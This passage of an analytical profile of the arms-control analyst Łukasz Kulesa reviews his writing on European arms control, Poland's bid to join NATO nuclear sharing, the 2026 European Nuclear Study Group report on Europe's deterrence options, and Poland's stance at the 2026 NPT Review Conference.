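Every European ally had accepted the American finding that Russia was in breach, but several doubted that Washington had tried everything before leaving the treaty. Kulesa feared a split between countries that found the American case persuasive and countries that wanted an independent European position. He pointed out that Europeans had always had mixed feelings about superpower arms control. They wanted fewer weapons, but they also worried that Washington might make a deal without consulting them, as some Central Europeans had worried during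 Obama's "reset" with Russia.

He sketched five possible futures. The two powers might extend New START or replace it with something similar. They might widen it to cover more weapons or include China. A third possibility was that they would let all treaties lapse, and a fourth was that they would rely on voluntary restraint and codes of conduct. Finally, they might stop counting strategic missiles and make separate agreements, with different groups of countries, on whatever capabilities were most destabilising. He thought only the last would leave Europeans much room to shape the outcome. The first came about, at least for a while, when Presidents Joe Biden and Putin extended New START for five years in February 2021.

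Kulesa doubted that an arms race would begin at once in a world without treaties, since new weapons are expensive and both powers already had what they needed. He expected the trouble to build up over time, as one side's missile defences prompted the other to add offensive weapons, and officials who no longer met or inspected each other's bases started to assume the worst. His ELN papers had described the same action-reaction cycle in the Baltic. He also thought China unlikely to race for parity. That forecast looks less safe now. The programme of the Carnegie Endowment's *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* included a panel on why China was building up its nuclear forces so quickly, although rapid growth is still some way from parity.

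### What Europeans could do

The easiest course was to carry on as what Kulesa called cheerleaders by urging the two powers to negotiate, offering to host the talks, and working on the non-nuclear parts of the agenda. He considered this productive and fairly uncontroversial, but was sceptical about the two bolder courses he examined.

In the first, Europeans would use rewards and threats. They could offer Washington higher defence budgets, or support over China, in return for an extension of New START. France and Britain could promise to join the next round of talks if the extension went through. Europeans could offer Russia a review of EU sanctions if it gave up particular missile programmes, and European countries could agree to host American missiles if Russia kept deploying its own. The most drastic threat would be to ask the United States to withdraw its nuclear bombs from Europe.

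Kulesa had proposed that withdrawal himself in 2009, but here he raised the possibility that a European request for it would lead the United States to disengage from Europe altogether. The two positions are compatible in principle, because an agreed NATO decision is very different from an ultimatum. Still, in 2009 he had more or less assumed that the American commitment was strong, and by 2020 he was treating it as something Europeans could damage.

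The second course was to deal with Moscow independently. Under one proposal, Russia would move its 9M729 missiles out of the European part of its territory in exchange for a promise from NATO's European members that the alliance would not deploy American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. French President Emmanuel Macron had said in November 2019 that Europe should take part in any negotiations on a successor to the INF Treaty. Kulesa thought the EU was highly unlikely to place itself between Washington and Moscow. Too many members depended on the United States for their security, the EU's diplomatic service had almost no capacity for such negotiations, and neither power was certain to take the EU seriously.

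His final recommendations were modest. EU members should contribute ideas on the future of arms control, starting with nuclear risk reduction, and lead on some non-nuclear problems, including weapons in space and the spread of missiles. They should also at least be willing to discuss among themselves how to put pressure on the two powers. This last point fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, in which he had just explained why they would probably never agree on any such pressure. His case for caution is convincing about the EU as an institution, but less so about France and Britain, whose arsenals gave them a direct claim to take part in the talks if they wanted to.

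### Artificial intelligence

Kulesa's institutional biographies do not list AI among his research interests, but the 2020 paper touches on it in several places. He expected nuclear-armed states to explore military uses of AI whatever happened to the treaties. He noted that arms control did not yet cover AI-enabled or fully autonomous weapons, and wanted a new strategic agenda to include both. But he warned that states might be unable to agree on verifiable limits on AI, either because of the nature of the technology or because the leading countries would want to protect their advantage.

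He nevertheless suggested a ban on lethal autonomous weapons as one area where the EU could take the initiative. The paper does not explain how inspectors would check such a ban, which, given his own warning about verification, would probably be the hard part.

### Why Poland asked to join nuclear sharing

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought Kulesa back to the subject of his first major paper, the American nuclear bombs in Europe. Polish governments had long avoided asking to take part in nuclear sharing because they expected a deployment in Poland to divide the allies and increase tension with Russia. On 5 October 2022 President Andrzej Duda said publicly that Poland would be willing to host the weapons and that he had discussed the possibility with American leaders. The Biden administration rejected the idea, as Rosa Hernández reported in *Poland Reignites Nuclear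 Sharing Conversation* (2022). Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki repeated the request more directly in June 2023.

Kulesa and Monika Sus, a political scientist at the Polish Academy of Sciences, tried to explain this change in *Breaking the silence* (Sus and Kulesa, 2023). The article appeared online on 24 December 2024, when Kulesa was at RUSI, but it is part of the *Nonproliferation Review*'s volume for 2023. They used a model by the American political scientist John Kingdon, in which governments change course when a pressing problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. Any one of these can exist for years without leading to change.

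The model suits the Polish case because nuclear sharing had already existed for decades. Sus and Kulesa found that the decisive outside events were the invasion and the announcement that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. They also considered it crucial that the Polish public and political elite had become more favourable to joining. Putin announced the Belarus deployment in March 2023, five months after Duda's statement, so it helps explain why Poland pressed harder rather than why it first raised the idea.

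Explaining the request did not mean that Kulesa supported it, and in 2014 he had argued against moving the bombs east. His argument about giving Russia a pretext had since weakened, because Russia announced its deployment in Belarus without NATO having moved any bombs. His warning about divided allies held up better. Sus and Kulesa connected Washington's reluctance to the wider argument over NATO's nuclear posture, and any sharing required American consent.

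In *Poland's push for NATO nuclear sharing is response to Russian aggression*, a June 2025 blog post that gives only her own views, Sus described two forms the Polish role could take. Poland could store bombs on its territory, or its new F-35 fighters could join the nuclear mission while the bombs stayed elsewhere. The second option would leave the "three no's" intact, at least on paper. Supporters of a Polish role also argued that aircraft could fly nuclear missions from Poland without mid-air refuelling. That is a military advantage, but it does not resolve Kulesa's 2014 objection about allied consent and American authorisation.

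Donald Tusk's government, which took office in December 2023, implicitly endorsed nuclear sharing but stopped pressing for it in public. According to Sus, the government was by then increasingly worried about President Trump's remarks on Article 5 and his readiness to re-engage with Russia. Tusk announced that he would talk to Macron, who had proposed a debate on extending France's nuclear deterrent to its European allies.

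## Return to PISM and writing on Europe's nuclear choices, 2026

Tusk's approach to France was part of a wider Polish search for protection that did not depend on Washington alone. On 7 March 2025 he told parliament that Poland had to pursue the most advanced capabilities, "including nuclear and modern unconventional weapons". The same month, Duda welcomed the idea of a French nuclear umbrella over Europe. But the treaty Poland and France signed in May contained no explicit provisions on nuclear deterrence, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Poland Considers Developing Nuclear Program*. In 2026 Kulesa wrote about Europe's alternatives to American protection, and about what Poland's interest in them meant for the NPT.

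He seems to have had no institutional affiliation for a few months after leaving RUSI in December 2025. *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which went to print on 4 February, lists him as an independent researcher. By July the European Leadership Network listed him at PISM again, so he probably returned there between February and July, with the title he had held before RUSI.

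### The deterrence gap

Kulesa was one of the report's eleven authors, who make up the European Nuclear Study Group, set up in 2024 by the Munich Security Conference, the Hertie School in Berlin and the University of St. Gallen. The university's *European Nuclear Study Group* gives February 2025 as the original target for the group's first findings. The group published the report a year later, on 11 February 2026, and presented it at that week's Munich conference, according to the university's *Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2026). By then, the group also had to take into account President Trump's first year back in office.

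According to the report, individual members may not agree with every argument, though all of them stand behind the general assessment. It does not identify who wrote which part. The report therefore indicates what Kulesa was willing to sign, but it is weak evidence of his view on any single point.

Bunde and colleagues define a deterrence gap as a situation in which adversaries see a growing mismatch between Europe's interests and its ability or willingness to defend them. The United States could create one by formally withdrawing its guarantee, but Bunde and colleagues also worry about a gap that grows slowly through delays and mixed signals. In their example, while a crisis in Asia absorbs Washington's attention, Moscow makes demands on a NATO member and explodes a nuclear device at sea to see whether the alliance holds together. The explosion might kill nobody, but European leaders would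 have to decide how to respond, and Moscow would be betting that they could not agree.

The authors judge each possible remedy by its credibility and feasibility. A deterrent is credible if the adversary believes the defender has the will and the forces to respond. It is feasible if governments can pay for it, stay within the law and keep political and public support. These standards often conflict because the forces most likely to convince Moscow tend to be the hardest to pay for and to defend legally.

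The paper's benchmark for sufficient forces is what the United States now commits to Europe, which favours the American option from the start. A French strategist might well object, because France's doctrine of "strict sufficiency" does not require it to match a larger opponent's arsenal.

### Five options

The main advantage of relying on the United States is that the forces already exist and Americans pay for most of them. The United States spends about a tenth of its roughly $850 billion defence budget on nuclear weapons, while Bunde and colleagues put French and British nuclear spending in the single-digit billions each. The larger arsenal also gives an American president more choices, so the United States can plausibly threaten a limited nuclear reply to a limited nuclear attack without accepting its own destruction as inevitable.

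The main obstacle is political, because an American government could demand concessions in return for protection. Trump's repeated statements that he intended to take over Greenland suggested that these might include territory. Yet analysts close to his administration cited this leverage as a reason for Washington to keep its guarantee credible. If they are right, the guarantee may well survive, but allies would have to give more in return.

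France and Britain could take a larger role without adding to the number of nuclear-armed states, and the authors consider this compatible with the NPT. In July 2025 the two governments declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. But they have only about 290 and 225 warheads respectively, and they designed these forces to protect their own vital interests by threatening massive retaliation. They have few ways to respond to a limited strike.

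The paper distinguishes what France and Britain could do alongside the United States from what they would have to do without it. Acting alongside it would require little new nuclear spending, while replacing it would require either much larger and more varied forces or allies who believed that Paris and London would risk destruction for them. Neither government wants to replace the United States, and France's 2027 presidential election could bring in a president who opposes even the smaller role.

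The more ambitious steps mentioned in the paper include basing French air-launched nuclear missiles in an allied country such as Poland. At that point Macron had ruled out permanent deployments abroad. On 2 March 2026 he announced a larger French arsenal and closer nuclear cooperation with eight countries, including Poland. According to PISM (2026), the allies would take part in French nuclear exercises and might host French nuclear forces in a crisis. PISM thought the plan could strengthen deterrence in Europe by better complementing American and NATO efforts. The plan was a substantial step, but it kept France in a supporting role rather than making it a replacement for the United States.

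A common European deterrent, or "Eurodeterrent", would go further by moving some or all of the authority to launch nuclear weapons from national leaders to a European body. Its appeal is that such a body would have a stake in defending every member, so nobody would need to ask whether Paris would risk itself for Warsaw. There are two main versions:

- National leaders could decide together. Bunde and colleagues expect this to produce paralysis, because a unanimous decision might come too late and even a majority vote might be too slow.
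- A single European official could decide. This would be much faster, but France and Britain would have to give up control of their weapons completely, and neither has shown any sign of agreeing.

Either version would probably also break the NPT, which bars nuclear-armed states from transferring control of their weapons to states without them. A federal European state might be able to inherit French or British nuclear status, but no such state is expected.

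Countries with their own nuclear weapons would not have to rely on another country's promise. A Polish or German threat to retaliate might also be more believable than a French one, because these countries are closer to Russia and have more to lose. But a state with its first few warheads would not yet have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate (a secure second-strike capability). Until it did, its programme would give Russia a reason to attack first. European states would also have to violate or leave the NPT, which, according to the paper, could end the treaty altogether.

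Relying on conventional forces alone would raise the fewest legal problems, and most of the spending would be useful whatever else Europe did. But the authors suggest that Europe might need around 15,000 missiles to threaten enough damage to deter nuclear use, or to put a large part of Russia's nuclear forces at risk, though they admit that exact estimates are hard to make. Even then, Russia could seize some territory and threaten a limited nuclear strike to keep it, and Europe could not reply in kind.

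Bunde and colleagues conclude that none of the five options is good and that American protection remains the most credible and feasible in the short term. They write that they do not advocate any single option, but their conclusion amounts to fairly clear advice that Europeans should keep the American guarantee for as long as they can, strengthen the French and British role and their own conventional forces, and start planning for an independent course. They recognise that Washington might take these preparations as a sign that Europe no longer needs it, but suggest that the prospect of European alternatives could also revive American interest in staying. They do not work out which reaction is more likely, although their advice depends heavily on the answer.

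The report assumes that Europeans can no longer take the American commitment for granted. This is its most notable premise in light of Kulesa's 2009 proposal that NATO withdraw American nuclear bombs from Europe.

### The prospects for a Polish weapon

According to the report, Poland has some public support for building its own bomb but very little of what it would need to do so. It lacks the nuclear material, and it has no enrichment plants, which could produce weapons-grade uranium, or reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Bunde and colleagues think a Polish programme would be even more exposed to a preventive attack than a German one.

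They expect a country of Poland's size to struggle to pay for building and maintaining an arsenal. The money would almost certainly come from its conventional rearmament, which most experts regard as essential to stopping a Russian attack. Poland would thus weaken its existing defences to pursue a deterrent that might not work for years. The authors acknowledge that this calculation could change if American, French and British protection all disappeared, or if an existing nuclear power decided to help.

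The polling is more favourable. In December 2024, 49 percent of Polish respondents said that their country should work on producing its own nuclear weapons, and 35 percent were against. In February 2025, 52.9 percent agreed that Poland should have nuclear weapons. The questions differed, and a person might want Poland to have such weapons without wanting it to build them, so these figures do not establish a rising trend. They do suggest that Poland is unusual, because when YouGov asked about national arsenals in Germany, Italy, Spain, Denmark and Sweden in April 2025, support ranged from 28 to 38 percent, and opponents outnumbered supporters in each country.

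### Poland and the NPT

New START expired on 5 February 2026, the day after the study group's report went to print. As the NPT's eleventh Review Conference approached that spring, disarmament was moving backwards and a war in the Middle East had deepened the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, published on 20 April, Kulesa (2026) expected the conference to be "an exercise in damage limitation". On the conference's opening day, the ELN reprinted his commentary in *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (Doyle, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of ten articles that also covers the five recognised nuclear powers.

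Poland's leaders had just made its position harder to explain. In February President Karol Nawrocki supported strengthening the country's security "even on a base of a nuclear potential", while respecting international rules. In March Tusk said that Poland would not be passive about nuclear security and would seek "the most autonomous actions possible" as its capabilities grew. Głos Polonii w USA's *Tusk signals* (2026) dates his statement to 3 March.

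Kulesa read these statements as evidence of how anxious Poles were about their security, not as a sign of an imminent change in policy. He pointed out that the debate was mostly about whether existing guarantees were credible. An independent Polish nuclear weapon would face strategic, legal, military, economic and technical obstacles, as well as the reactions of partners and adversaries. He also argued that undermining the NPT would be against Poland's national interest, because the country had presented itself as a strong supporter of a rules-based international order.

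Reputation is a rather weak argument for a government that fears invasion, but Kulesa gives a more practical one later in the commentary. Poland is preparing to build its first nuclear power plant with foreign partners, and the NPT's third pillar supports such cooperation. Damaging the treaty would therefore put Poland's own energy plans at risk.

He also notes that Poland is not seeking enrichment or reprocessing facilities, which the study group found it lacked. A country that wanted to keep a weapons option open would have good reason to acquire them, so their absence is better evidence for his view than anything Polish politicians said. However, it only supports a judgement about the near future, since a government could change its plans.

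His distinction between debate and policy is harder to maintain for nuclear hedging, or preparing the means to build a weapon later. Hedging begins well before any decision to build a weapon, so a country can move towards it while its official policy on the NPT stays the same. Tusk's remark about autonomous action is compatible with such a move. Kulesa warns that the NPT may come under strain from states with secret programmes and from declining support among middle powers that used to be among its strongest advocates. He gives South Korea and Poland as examples of countries that may be considering hedging. Poland was not among his examples in 2014.

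The warning is also in tension with the report he had signed two months earlier. Bunde and colleagues suggest that it might be prudent for European governments to maintain "nuclear latency", the technological and industrial capacity to develop nuclear weapons if necessary, for diplomatic leverage and flexibility. This is close to what Kulesa calls hedging. The two texts can be reconciled, because latency might help one country while weakening a treaty that protects all of them, and the report's disclaimer leaves him free to disagree. But he does not address a hard practical question in the Polish debate, which is how much of this capacity Poland could build before the harm outweighed the benefit.

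### Forecasts and the Polish statement

Most of the commentary is about what Kulesa expected Polish diplomats to do in New York. He thought they would restate Poland's commitment to the treaty, criticise Russia's nuclear posture and its deployments in Belarus, and press China to explain its nuclear expansion. They would also defend NATO's nuclear sharing as legal and support new arms control talks that covered non-strategic weapons. He expected them to avoid confronting the United States, Britain and France over their own nuclear policies, and thought they might suggest that any greater reliance on nuclear weapons was a temporary response to a worse security environment.

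He gave much less space to his own advice. He wrote that Poland could help sustain the NPT by reaffirming its adherence and supporting proposals to strengthen all three pillars. He thought Poland's choices about its domestic nuclear capabilities could also help reinforce the norm against proliferation if it combined them with a clear recommitment to the treaty. In his view, the treaty's long-term survival would depend less on this one conference than on whether its members still believed it served their security and economic development.

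The Conference ran from 27 April to 22 May. Poland's statement to the committee on nuclear disarmament closely matched his forecast (Republic of Poland, 2026). Poland described nuclear sharing as "fully compliant with the NPT", condemned the nuclear build-up in Belarus and Kaliningrad, and asked China to engage more openly in arms control. It also wanted future treaties to cover the thousands of non-strategic warheads that current agreements leave out.

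The statement does not criticise Poland's nuclear-armed allies by name, although its call for transparency about arsenals, doctrines and modernisation applies to every nuclear-weapon state. Nor does it describe greater reliance on nuclear weapons as temporary, as Kulesa had suggested Poland might. Polish diplomats called nuclear sharing an "essential pillar" of the country's security and demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. They also said that the structure of global security was being "systematically" dismantled, which fits his expectation that the meeting would mostly be about limiting damage.

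These predictions were fairly safe, since Poland had held most of the positions for years. They show that Kulesa knew the official line well, but they do little to test his more important judgement, that Polish policy would stay within the treaty while the domestic debate became bolder.

### The dispute over warheads

In April, Kulesa wrote that Poland had signalled its interest in joining nuclear sharing. By the summer, the prospects looked better than when the Biden administration had turned the idea down. Bartosz Grodecki, head of the National Security Bureau, where Kulesa once worked, reported "enormous openness" in Washington after a visit in July. In Polskie Radio's *US open to Poland joining NATO's Nuclear Sharing program, expert says* (2026), the arms control expert and former NATO official William Alberque also thought the United States was open to the idea, and said Washington could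 certify Polish F-35s to carry American B61-12 bombs.

On 27 August Deputy Defence Minister Paweł Zalewski met Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, at NATO headquarters. When reporters then asked whether a larger American presence in Poland might include nuclear weapons, Zalewski said Poland did not want warheads on its territory but did want to take part in NATO's nuclear deterrence, according to Notes From Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026). Marcin Przydacz, Nawrocki's senior foreign policy aide, replied that Poland should host them. Former defence minister Mariusz Błaszczak, from the opposition Law and Justice party, said refusing warheads meant, in practice, giving up nuclear sharing.

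Błaszczak's objection does not address the option Sus had described in 2025, in which Poland would provide aircraft but the bombs would be stored elsewhere. That option would also avoid the eastward move that Kulesa had opposed in 2014. But supporters of hosting want a visible American commitment on Polish soil, and Polish aircraft without bombs in Poland would be a weaker symbol of that commitment.

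Within hours Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz gave an assurance that nothing had changed and that Poland was still interested in joining. Świerczyński (2026), in *Ból głowy od głowic*, noted that the minister did not directly address warheads. Świerczyński also reported that the Americans were reserved about spreading nuclear weapons to more territory, though this did not mean they were blocking a Polish role. Zalewski may therefore have been describing the version of nuclear sharing that Poland was most likely to get.

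Kulesa's April account was broadly right, because both sides in the dispute wanted Poland to join NATO's nuclear sharing programme. But he treated Polish interest as a single position and did not suggest that the president and the government might disagree about where the bombs should be. Nawrocki told the newspaper Fakt that acquiring nuclear weapons through the programme would benefit Poland's security (PAP, *Joining Nuclear Sharing programme would boost Poland's security*). On 3 September, in Do Rzeczy's *Zalewski* (2026), the deputy minister repeated that Poland wanted to join nuclear sharing and play a larger part in NATO's nuclear deterrence.
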